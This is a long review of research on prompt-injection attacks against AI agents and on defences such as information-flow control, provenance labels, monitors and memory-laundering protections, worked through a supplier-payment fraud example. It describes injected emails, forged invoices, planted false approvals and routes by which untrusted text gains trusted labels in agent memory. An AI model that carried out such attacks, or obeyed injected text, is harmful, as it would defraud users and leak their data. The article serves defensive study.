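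When the prompt stated where each report came from, both GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B distinguished reports based on separate observations from those based on a shared one. GPT-5.4's choices moved by about 70 points depending on which kind it received. Qwen3.5-27B's choices moved by 58.7 points when a separate observation replaced the shared one, but by only 2 points when a report was repeated and 5.7 when a second speaker gave the same report.

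Models did much worse when they had to notice repetition for themselves. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether a fact's source affects how models choose between conflicting facts. Earlier studies had found that models prefer passages that are more relevant to the question or appear more often. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. They attributed each fact to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media account, and measured how the attribution changed the probability of each answer.

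The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. But when a fact from a social media account appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's version, even though both copies came from the same account. The models responded mainly to the repeated text and much less to the number of accounts behind it. Repeating the fact moved their preference by 30 points on average, while naming two accounts at the top of a single copy moved it by only 6.

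Telling models to consider credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues then trained one small model to give the same answers with and without the repeated text. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference for better sources. It also worked for types of source not included in the training. However, source preferences are only useful if the attribution is genuine, and the sender of an email writes the attribution and can falsify it.

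The way software divides up a text can change its influence. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words of evidence, either as one record or as four. Splitting one source's material into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, while merging material from four sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. The effect stayed in the same direction when the researchers matched the length and layout of the prompts. Document search tools routinely cut long texts into pieces, so a long false notice could gain weight just from being split.

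Zhang and colleagues improved some of this simply by restating the facts about each source before the model answered. In Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 point to 25.6. Organising the facts by source and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4. The same changes barely affected how a smaller Qwen model used the records. A company could similarly show its assistant a sender's history next to each claim, if the company's software keeps that history and can identify the sender.

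### Low failure rates and repeated attempts

Developers now test new models for resistance to injection before release. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every injection test in the document. Anthropic qualifies that result, and a company can't tell from a comparison with an older model how often an attack will succeed. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models in Anthropic's agent tests. This matters because refusing harmful requests is the only defence a model has left if it mistakes a stranger's order for its user's.

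Even a very low success rate for a fixed set of attacks can be misleading, because attackers can write new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) deals with attackers who study a defence and adapt to it. Ye and colleagues cite it as evidence that human testers routinely reach success rates near 100% against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores.

The usual reply is that a model doesn't have to be perfect if little is at stake. This is a good argument for an agent that can only sort newsletters into folders. If one injection in a hundred works, a few newsletters end up in the wrong place, and a strict check on every action would be more trouble than the mistakes. But the stakes depend on the agent's tools as well as its task. Copilot was only summarising a mailbox when EchoLeak sent a user's files to an attacker.

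The reply also assumes that an attacker who fails once gives up. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts aren't independent. A model that ignores a message once will probably ignore an exact copy, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than 1% on the next try. When an attacker can keep trying, an average reflects the real risk less accurately than the scoring Lupinacci and colleagues used, in which one success is enough.

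Defenders can make retrying harder. A mail filter can block a sender after a few suspicious messages, and a fraudster who writes to a company's assistant usually doesn't find out why an attempt failed. But many attackers can open their own account with the same assistant and practise there until an attack works.

For payments, even an attack success rate of one in 10,000 would be too high. If an injected email has a 1% chance of diverting an $8,200 payment, the fraudster makes $82 per email on average. If better training cuts the chance to one in 10,000, the average is still 82 cents, far more than an email costs to send. The model would then stop nearly every attempt, but the fraud would still be profitable, so the company also needs a check on payments that doesn't depend on how the model reads the email.

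## Can software outside the model track where content came from?

A company that can't rely on a model to resist every malicious email can put a check in the software around the model. That software runs every tool, so it has a record of which text came from the inbox and which came from the user, and it can refuse to make a payment even if the model requests it. The usual method is information-flow control, in which the software labels each piece of data, works out the label of anything a program derives from it, and limits how data with each label can be used.

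### The least trusted input

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in 1976. Every value has a label, and the labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join, which is the lowest label at or above both. The simplest lattice for trust has two labels, with "trusted" below "untrusted". If a program computes z from x and y, then

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

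where ⊔ stands for the join. The join of trusted and untrusted is untrusted, so an output is only as trusted as its least trusted input.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes labels that list everyone who could have written the data. The label on a summary of one email from the supplier and one from a stranger would list both senders. Secrecy labels list who may read the data, so text that combines two documents may go only to people allowed to read both.

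Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model added rules about what a program may do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that under these rules, a program that reads data below its own integrity level drops to that level, and no program may write to anything above its level. An assistant that has read a stranger's email therefore drops to the stranger's level and may no longer make payments. This applies however reliable the agent that relayed the email is, so a trusted agent can't raise the label of what it passes on.

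The rule is restrictive because a language model processes its whole input at once. Nobody can tell for certain which words influenced which part of the output, so it is safest to assume that every word influenced all of it. A single email then lowers the label of every later action. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in simulated applications. When they added labels and policies to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, no attack succeeded, but the share of messaging tasks the agent completed fell from 93.3% to 20%.

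### Planning before anyone reads the email

Debenedetti and colleagues tackled this problem in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Their system, CaMeL, builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split an agent into two models. Suppose the user asks for payment of the supplier's latest invoice. A planning model sees only this request and the list of tools, and writes a short program:

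1. Find the latest email from the supplier that contains an invoice.
2. Get the amount and the account number from it.
3. Pay that amount to that account.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. For step 2, it gives the email to another model, which has no tools and can only return the two values. The interpreter stores each value with a record of its sources and of who may read it. If the email also contains an order to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, the order may mislead the reading model, but that model can't send anything. The planning model never receives the order, so the program stays the same.

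The false account number gets further, because step 3 was written to use whatever number the email contained. Before paying, CaMeL's interpreter checks a policy that someone has written for the payment tool. If the policy requires account numbers to come from the user or the company's supplier file, the interpreter refuses, since its record shows that this one came from an email. If the policy requires only that the user asked for a payment, the money goes to the fraudster, because CaMeL cannot check whether the number is right.

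Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and that no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

Other teams have found larger drawbacks. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured a drop of about 20% in completed tasks and about five times the token use. In *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL with a GPT-5.6 model completed 57% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 73.8% for the unprotected agent. It completed none of the tasks on AgentDyn, a more open-ended benchmark. The fixed plan probably explains much of that failure, because the planner can't adapt to results it never sees.

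Li and colleagues also recorded successful attacks on CaMeL. In the worst group of AgentDojo attacks, 36% succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with the original result. The two teams may have used different policies or counted successes differently. Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo sometimes counts an attack as successful even when a policy has blocked the tool, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

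CaMeL's labels also miss some leaks. If a program takes one branch when a secret is true and another when it is false, an observer who sees which branch ran learns the secret, even though the program never copied it. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against their own system, one of which used an error the attacker triggered.

### FIDES and its release by Microsoft

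FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose its next step after each tool result. If a result is less trusted than what the model has read so far, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool unread. It can also ask a separate model without tools to work on the contents, and the answer goes into a new variable. If the planning model opens the variable itself, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted.

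To decide whether to create a calendar entry, the planner may only need to know whether an email asks for a meeting. In such cases, FIDES can restrict the separate model's answer to yes or no. A policy can allow actions based on that answer because an attacker can't fit an instruction into a single bit. But an attacker can still cause a false answer. If the planner asks whether the supplier has changed banks, the fraudster's email will produce a false "yes".

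Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the tool's policy, which can set separate requirements for the decision to make the call and for each argument. For example, a messaging tool might require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but accept untrusted message text. A payment tool should also require a trusted account number.

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent, with and without labels. The percentages are for tasks completed when there was no attack.

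| AgentDojo with GPT-4o | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Successful injections in attack tests | 152 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the four groups, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with labels and 84% for the unprotected agent. Hiding text in variables therefore recovered only part of the drop in task completion caused by the labels. FIDES did worst on travel. The policies there let the ordinary agent use many tools even after it had read untrusted text, and GPT-4o often misused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with labels grew from 8 points to 16.

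The security result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, which a company can't do for attacks nobody has written yet. Narisetty and colleagues expect labeling to fail in real deployments. For instance, if a user pastes a stranger's email into the chat, the software gives the email the user's label.

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that sorts GitHub issues. In an issue, a stranger tells the agent to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a public comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but the software labels the contents private. The commenting tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment or asks a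 person to decide.

In this release, developers label the data that each tool returns, and anything unlabelled counts as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the mail reader, the software trusts strangers' emails. Microsoft has asked users whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That seems the better default for an agent that can spend money, although it would block harmless work until developers had labelled every tool. Once untrusted text enters the model's sequence, the software treats the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes that text.

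### When the text has to decide the next step

For some requests, the agent can't tell what steps to take until it has read some data. If a user says "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", the agent has to get its next steps from the list. Costa and colleagues classed about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its messaging tasks as data-dependent. A trust label can't distinguish a genuine to-do item from an injected one, because both are instructions from the same source. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks most of the resulting actions, which Costa and colleagues regard as correct.

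Labels would be less of a burden if the agent could plan around them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model information about the labels and policies. The model has to justify opening a variable, and it can ask the user to endorse the contents, which changes their label to trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

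Kolluri and colleagues also object to how researchers usually measure the effect of labels on task completion. Many agents in real use ask a person to approve each sensitive action. An unprotected agent's completion rate therefore depends on a lot of human help, while the rates for CaMeL and FIDES depend on none. With nobody to approve actions, an ordinary agent using o3-mini could complete only 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks. The figure was 35.5% for the same agent with labels, 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia.

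With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% compared with 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals. This is a reasonable argument for labels at a company whose staff would otherwise confirm every payment, but a weaker one for an owner who has already accepted the risk of letting an agent act alone.

An endorsement also covers more than an approval does, because a user who endorses the supplier's notice makes the account number trusted for the rest of the run. A politely worded notice gives the user no reason to hesitate. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would spot and stop any action that came from an injection, which is optimistic given how rarely users of coding agents refuse a request.

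### Tracing an action back to its reasons

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The program lets an email determine the agent's next step if that step has a sound justification leading back to the user's request. It builds a graph as the agent works, with a point for each text and each action. Arrows show which texts the model had in its sequence when it chose an action, and which action brought in each new text.

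Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice, and the invoice includes a line saying that company policy also requires a $400 service charge, payable to a different account. ARGUS handles this in several steps:

1. A language model divides the invoice into passages and marks each one benign or anomalous. It marks the service charge as anomalous, because nothing the agent has read shows that such a policy exists.
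2. When the assistant proposes the $400 payment, ARGUS traces each argument back through the graph and finds that the account number came from the anomalous passage.
3. It then checks whether the benign passages alone would support the payment. They don't, so ARGUS blocks it and tells the assistant what to verify before trying again.
4. For every proposed action, it also checks that the action stays within limits drawn from the user's original request.

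Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on AgentLure, a benchmark they built with the help of four frequent users of agents, whom they hired. It has 40 tasks that an agent can't complete from the user's words alone, and 320 attacks written to fit those tasks. An unprotected agent using GPT-4o-mini carried out 28.8% of the attacks, and it completed 92.5% of the tasks when there was no attack. With ARGUS, it carried out 3.8% of the attacks and completed 87.5% of the tasks. A simpler defence allows only the tools that the user's request seems to need, so it can't stop a theft that uses the same payment tool as the real task. With that defence, the agent carried out 8.8% of the attacks and completed 65% of the tasks.

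ARGUS did not help the agent complete the user's task during attacks. The completion rate was 34.1% with ARGUS and 38.4% without it, so an attacker who only wants to disrupt the work would still often succeed.

ARGUS relies on language models for its main judgements, so it can't offer the kind of guarantee CaMeL aims for. The model that marks passages matters most, since attacks succeeded 25% of the time when the researchers removed it. They also tested attackers who knew the whole design and could see why earlier attempts had failed. The overall success rate rose only to 5.9%, but for attacks hidden in messages from other agents it rose from 2.5% to 15%. An agent that hands over a task normally says what the user wants or has approved, so a false claim about this looks ordinary.

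One attack that got through used a forged invoice. The attacker's account number was the only one available, and the payment followed logically from the invoice. Weng and colleagues say that ARGUS can't prove that a document is authentic, and they recommend combining it with signed records, checks on the issuer and comparisons with other records. In the supplier example, checking the company's own file would show that the number had changed.

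### Checking authority as well as origin

Li and colleagues' PACE system checks separately where a tool call came from and whether the user authorised it. The origin check keeps a graph of how values move between texts, tools and actions. If untrusted text or secret data can reach an action that the tool's rules class as unsafe, PACE looks for the least disruptive way to break the connection, which usually means blocking the call. The authority check builds a permission with limits such as purpose, arguments, budget and expiry. It uses only the user's authenticated request to do this, so an email can't widen the permission. PACE then compares the permission with what the call would do.

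Li and colleagues tested combinations of these checks on 1,167 cases with a Qwen model. On the AgentDojo cases, 37.4% of attacks succeeded with no defence, and either check alone reduced this to zero. But the origin check alone reduced the share of tasks completed from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the authority check alone reduced it to 64.6%. On the AgentDyn cases, the agent completed no tasks with only the origin check. An untrusted origin alone is therefore a poor reason to block an action. Most useful work depends on text that the user didn't write, and the difference between a proper payment and a theft is often whether the user authorised it.

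The version of PACE used in the main tests can restore a call that the origin check blocked if the authority check accepts it. Its highest attack success rate on AgentDojo was 8.1%, with GPT-5.6. It completed nearly as many tasks as the unprotected agent on the full benchmarks, but only half as many on the smaller AgentDyn sample (33.3% compared with 66.7%). The full mathematical guarantees apply to a stricter version of PACE, which Li and colleagues did not evaluate.

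*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the sources of the details within a single payment. In its example, the user asks the agent to pay account B, but the invoice contains an instruction to pay account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but the recipient has to come from the user or from trusted settings. A single label for the whole invoice can't express this rule. If the user names only the supplier, the same rule implies that the agent should take the account number from the company's file.

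PROVISO is a small neural network that learns from past outcomes which of two actions to choose, rather than enforcing the rule directly. It receives text marked by its role, such as user request or tool output. On AgentDojo, it allowed 0.28% of attacks and completed 87.6% of tasks when there was no attack, one task fewer than the best of the other defences. For this test, it first ran both options in a copy of the environment, which would be difficult with a real bank. Yan and colleagues did not test attacks designed to beat PROVISO, and the network must be retrained for each setting.

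*AGENT-SENTRY* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares an agent's actions with records of its past runs, both normal and under attack. The records show which tools the agent used, in what order, and where each action got its data. The software blocks patterns it has seen only in attacks. If a pattern is new or occurs in both kinds of run, a language model checks the action against the user's request. This model sees no retrieved text, so instructions in an email can't influence it. On AgentDojo, Agent-Sentry blocked over 96% of attacks and preserved up to 98% of the agent's usefulness. It would probably do little against a false invoice, since a payments assistant normally reads an invoice and pays the account on it.

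### Running the agent again

Software can also check what caused an action by running the agent again with different input. MELON, a 2025 defence, repeats the run with the user's request masked. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the outside text probably caused it, and MELON treats the call as an attack.

Weng and colleagues tested MELON on AgentLure. Only 1.6% of attacks succeeded, fewer than with ARGUS, but the agent completed just 65% of tasks without an attack and 10.9% with one. Completion rates were probably low because legitimate actions in AgentLure also depend on outside text. If a bill lists the amount and payee, the agent may propose the same payment even without the user's request.

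AttriGuard keeps the user's request and weakens the outside text. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard rewrites what the tools have returned so that it no longer gives commands but keeps the facts the task needs. It then has the agent repeat the step from the same earlier history, because small differences in the agent's earlier choices could otherwise change the result. If the agent still proposes a call with much the same meaning, AttriGuard allows it. If an email contains a hidden order to forward the inbox, the agent should no longer propose the forwarding call after the rewriting.

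He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with four models, and it blocked every attack in a fixed set. With this defence, the agent completed about 3% fewer tasks and used roughly twice as many tokens. When attackers knew the defence and could keep refining their text, 6.6% of attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82% for other defences that had done well on the fixed set.

Both methods test what influenced an action, but a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust*. The polite notice with the false account number is an example. It contains no instructions, so there is little for AttriGuard, which is meant to keep facts like the account number, to remove. The payment would therefore probably still appear in the second run.

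He et al. exclude cases in which the user lets untrusted text fully determine an action or one of its critical arguments. An example would be a request to pay whatever account the latest invoice lists.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most results for these systems come from fixed sets of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that defences based on training or filtering also looked strong until researchers designed attacks to beat them. They accept that software with fixed rules should be harder to beat than a model trained to spot suspicious text, but they want evidence from attackers who know the rules.

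They ran such a test on Progent, a defence that checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of permissions. By default, a language model writes the permissions and can widen them as the agent reads more. This departs from an old principle in computer security, that the program guarding sensitive actions should be small enough to verify. The researchers therefore wrote injections that presented the malicious action as a routine step somebody had already authorised, hoping the model would add it to the list.

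The specially designed injections were no more effective against Progent than ordinary ones. Averaged over three groups of AgentDojo tasks, they succeeded 2.6% of the time, while ordinary injections succeeded 4.2% of the time with Progent and 25.8% without it. Progent's developers had found similarly low rates with GPT-4o. But Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under the ordinary attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

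This is encouraging but weak evidence. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that ignored every injection in the office tasks even without a defence. The researchers tried only one attack template, and its gentler wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. They did not attack CaMeL or FIDES. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle.

Li and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on PACE, using an automated search for attacks that would make the agent exceed the user's authority. The search succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against the unprotected agent and in none against PACE.

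Neither test covers an attacker who needs only actions the agent is already allowed to take, a case Narisetty and colleagues name as the next thing to study. A fraudster who sends a false invoice is one example. The user did ask to pay the supplier, so the fraudster has to change only the account number. The payment software can catch this only if someone has written a rule about where account numbers may come from.

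## What happens to a trust label when content is summarised, decoded or repeated?

A rule that account numbers may come only from trusted sources depends on the label attached to each number. Software can keep labels accurate when it copies a value from one variable to another. This is harder when a language model rewrites the content, because the model produces new text that doesn't carry the old label. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that labels can disappear when models paraphrase and combine their inputs.

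*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways an attacker's text can gain a trusted label in an agent's long-term memory.

### Three routes to a trusted label

When an agent summarises untrusted text, the summary can appear to come from a trusted source. Suppose a research agent visits a web page that a fraudster has made to look like a supplier's, and saves a note of the supplier's supposed new account number. The software labels the note by its author, one of the company's own agents, and keeps no link to the page. Three weeks later, the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice from the supplier, and the assistant finds the note.

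A trusted tool can have the same effect. The company's document search is genuine and has a good record, so the software labels its results as trusted. But suppliers can upload invoices to the document store, and a fraudster has uploaded one through a hijacked account. When the assistant searches for the supplier's bank details, it receives the fraudster's account number, labelled as trusted because it came from the search tool.

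An attacker can also fake agreement between sources. The fraudster sends the number by email, publishes it on a web page and repeats it in an uploaded invoice. Software that accepts any claim with two or more sources will accept this one, although the three copies have the same author and are no stronger evidence than a single report.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports a small controlled test of laundering, in which untrusted content gains trust by passing through a tool. A memory that gave less weight to untrusted sources resisted a false statement from the web. When the same statement came through a trusted tool, the attack succeeded every time, but it failed every time if the tool's output kept its source's untrusted label.

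### Summaries that lose their source

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had models turn outside content into memory notes, then gave an agent the notes and a later task. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the notes, the agent carried out the attacker's action in 93.3% of the malicious cases the researchers wrote. When a smaller Qwen model wrote the notes, on cases adapted from AgentDojo, the rate was only 8.3%. But 99.0% of the smaller model's notes presented the outside content as the user's own history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. A low attack success rate is therefore poor evidence that a memory's labels are right.

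Naming the source in the text of the notes didn't help by itself. In one set of cases, attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time with notes that named their source and 86.7% with ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues had more success with labels that the platform stores separately and the model can't edit. In their system, each claim in a note has no more authority than its least trusted source, and software checks that authority before a payment or other risky action. No unauthorised action got through while the stored labels were intact.

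Some software discards the labels before the model summarises. Coding agents that work for hours have to compress their history to make room for more. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested this step in nine open-source coding agents by planting a false approval in material the agent would read. Five turn the whole conversation into plain text before summarising it, and their summaries recorded the false approval as the user's instruction in 87% to 100% of trials. The other four keep each message's author as a separate piece of data, and none of them did this in 15 trials each. Their summaries often included the planted text too, but presented it as something the agent had read in a document.

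Dabirsiaghi also tried a repair in which software compares each summary with the user's real messages. It caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate content. Keeping the authors separate in the first place looks better.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs each memory entry and links it to the earlier entries that influenced it. The links are needed because the agent's signature is genuine even on a note it derived from untrusted outside content. The system blocks sensitive actions that depend on such notes.

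The difficulty is that the system has to estimate how strongly each entry influenced the note, and it ignores links below a chosen threshold. In a test where the estimates weakened with each rewriting, a threshold of 0.30 looked safe for one rewriting, but a chain of five needed 0.10. A lower threshold will also catch more harmless notes.

### Labels that follow the channel

Louck's defence, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), uses ordinary software outside the model, called a monitor, to label content by the channel it came through when the agent stores it. The wording has no effect on the label, so an attacker gains nothing by writing "verified by the finance department" in an email. Content from the user or a trusted tool may drive consequential actions such as payments. The agent's own notes may only inform its answers. Outside content has no authority, although the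 agent may mention it in an answer along with its source.

As in other forms of information-flow control, anything made from untrusted content is also labelled untrusted, including the agent's own notes and the output of a trusted tool that the agent has given untrusted text.

Before a payment, the monitor works through these steps:

1. It takes the value that matters most, here the account number, from the proposed payment.
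2. It looks for untrusted items in memory that put this number forward. If there are none, it allows the payment.
3. If there are some, it counts the independent trusted sources that confirm the number. Two or more are enough to endorse it, and the payment goes ahead.
4. Otherwise it needs a fresh, single-use approval from the user for this exact payment.
5. Without that approval, it refuses.

The fraudster's email, web page and invoice don't count towards the two sources, because all three are untrusted. The monitor also logs its decisions so that any later change to the log would be detectable.

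The rule about tools has a gap, because the monitor can track what the assistant passes to a tool but not what the tool reads by itself. In the supplier example, the assistant sends the document search a harmless query, and the search returns the fraudster's invoice. The monitor will treat that result as untrusted only if the company has left the search off its list of trusted tools. A company should therefore list only tools that outsiders can't write to, such as a supplier register that only the finance team can edit.

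Passing distrust on so widely also marks results as untrusted because of content that had no real influence on them. *Sightline* (2026) calls this "label creep" and reduces it by estimating which inputs shaped an output. In an agent running on a small Qwen model, the method removed half of the excess labels but missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. None of 34 attack calls got past a policy like that of FIDES. A company might accept the 3.9% error rate for calendar entries, but it seems high for payments.

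### Who can endorse a new account number?

Louck counts two sources as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, different administrators and no shared source of data. A company's internal supplier register and a bank's confirmation would qualify, but two services from the same vendor would not.

Louck ran tests with three models in which an attacker took over some of the trusted sources. The attack failed when only one compromised source vouched for the attacker's value. When the attacker controlled two sources with the same provider, attacks succeeded 67% of the time against a monitor that only counted sources, and never against one that also checked who ran them. When the two sources had different providers, attacks succeeded 67% of the time against both monitors, but requiring three sources stopped them.

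This test covers a compromised source that confirms an untrusted number. If a compromised trusted tool supplies the number, the monitor finds no untrusted item in step 2 and allows the payment without requiring a second source. The two-source rule therefore gives less protection against a compromised tool than the test suggests.

A genuine change of bank creates a different problem. The company's register still holds the old number, so it can't confirm the new one, and there may be no second independent source. In that case, the user has to decide. Louck acknowledges that nobody has measured how often two independent sources are available for routine actions.

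*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) extends endorsement to memory that many users share. Each verified identity can endorse an entry once, and the entry becomes available to everyone after it receives a required number of endorsements. Attackers with fewer identities than that number can't approve an entry by themselves, but honest reviewers can still approve a false one.

### Three theorems about a small model

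Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise an item's trust label by laundering it. Let D(x) be the label a defence gives to item x, and let t be any sequence of the three routes. The defence is malleable if, for some x and t, D(t(x)) is more trusted than D(x), although no trusted party has agreed to the change. The three theorems concern whether an untrusted item can ever authorise a consequential action without proper endorsement:

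1. Any defence that decides from an item's content, or from a lineage link that depends on the content, is malleable, and an attacker can make an untrusted item authorise an action.
2. If the monitor doesn't label content by origin when the agent stores it, an attacker can do the same. Labelling at that moment is therefore necessary within the model.
3. A defence that ties authority to origin, and raises it only on two independent trusted sources or a fresh user approval, is not malleable and never lets this happen.

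A program called a model checker established these results by going through every state of a simplified system with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two sources. For the third theorem, it found no violation in 3,270 reachable states. Louck also argues that this theorem holds for any number of items and sessions. The checker verified the main step of that argument, but the extension to larger systems relies on reasoning by hand.

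The third theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because the model's condition for allowing an action is the same as the security property being tested. It is still useful, because it shows that no sequence of paraphrasing, storing and endorsing bypasses that condition. The second theorem shows only that this design fails without labels at entry, not that every possible defence needs them. All three theorems assume that the monitor labels each channel correctly.

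### The eight-model benchmark

Louck then compared five set-ups on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5-chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the direct attack, the agent's memory held the attacker's content unchanged. In the other attacks, the content had first gone through one of the laundering routes. The last column covers legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed.

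| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring content for trustworthiness | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage tracking | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Information-flow control that assumes clean memory | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 47% for lineage tracking averages very different results. Lineage tracking stopped faked agreement because the links to the planted items were still there, but it gave essentially no protection against summaries and trusted tools.

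This version of lineage tracking trusted a note whenever the links were inconclusive. Louck also tested the opposite default, distrusting such notes, with three models. Laundering by summary then fell from 78% to 0%, but laundering through a tool still succeeded 74% of the time. The agent also could no longer carry out any legitimate action whose lineage was unclear.

A better content filter would not have solved the problem either. When a model scored each memory for signs of malice, the only threshold that stopped every laundering attack also blocked every legitimate action. At the thresholds that allowed all legitimate actions, at least 25.9% of attacks got through.

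TMA-NM's zero rate comes from 192 attempts on each route, so the true rate could be as high as 2%. But the monitor applies a fixed rule, so the result mainly confirms that it follows that rule. The result should hold for newer models too, as long as the labels are right. The 68% rate for undefended agents depends much more on the model, and current models may do better.

In a related study with the same eight models, Louck removed parts of TMA-NM one at a time. Without origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. Without endorsement, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 96% to 77%. Removing the log affected neither attack success nor task completion. The security therefore depends on the labels, while endorsement lets the agent use outside information that somebody has confirmed.

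The labels also survived in Mem0, a commercial-grade memory system that rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in 50% of episodes without TMA-NM and in none of the 96 episodes with it. Mem0 could change the text but not the monitor's separate record of where each item came from.

### Clean memory and correct labels

The information-flow baseline scored exactly the same as no defence. Louck describes it as in the style of CaMeL and FIDES, but the software in this test treated everything in memory as trusted, so it had no untrusted labels to act on. Jiang and colleagues point out that the baseline's failures don't show that every deployment of CaMeL or FIDES would fail under the same attacks.

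The weakness could still exist in some deployments. Ouyang and Hou say that FIDES doesn't keep its labels when a model writes a new memory entry, so a company that added long-term memory without also storing the labels would have much the same problem. Nobody has shown with this benchmark how either system performs when its memory stores the labels.

Every result for TMA-NM also depends on correct labels at entry. If the company lists a public mailbox as a trusted channel, the monitor will preserve that wrong label. Xu and colleagues tested their own defence with such errors. When 20% of the labels were missing, no attack succeeded, because the software treated unlabelled content as untrusted, but the agent completed only 81.4% of confirmed legitimate actions. When an attacker could forge 10% of the user confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

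The monitor also has to identify which memory supplied the account number. This was simple in the main benchmark because the test recorded where each item came from. The study behind the ablation matched text instead, and Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade this by disguising the value. The monitor may also miss a number that the agent pieces together from several notes in its own reasoning.

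### Biased answers and the user's approval

TMA-NM controls what the agent does, but it doesn't stop untrusted memories from influencing what the agent tells its user. In Louck's tests, biased answers remained common under every defence.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, found that an agent's accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85.0% to 30.0% when 360 false statements made up 1.2% of its memory. The statements contained no instructions, and a filter that caught 83.2% of indirect injections in another test rejected none of them. All 360 were correctly labelled untrusted, but the label recorded only where they came from, not whether they were true.

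Louck has a good reason to let untrusted content inform answers, because suppressing it can also suppress true answers. Karunanidhi tried ranking untrusted memories much lower, and accuracy under attack rose to 47.5%. But in a memory where the true answers had also come through untrusted channels, the same ranking reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2% with no attacker involved.

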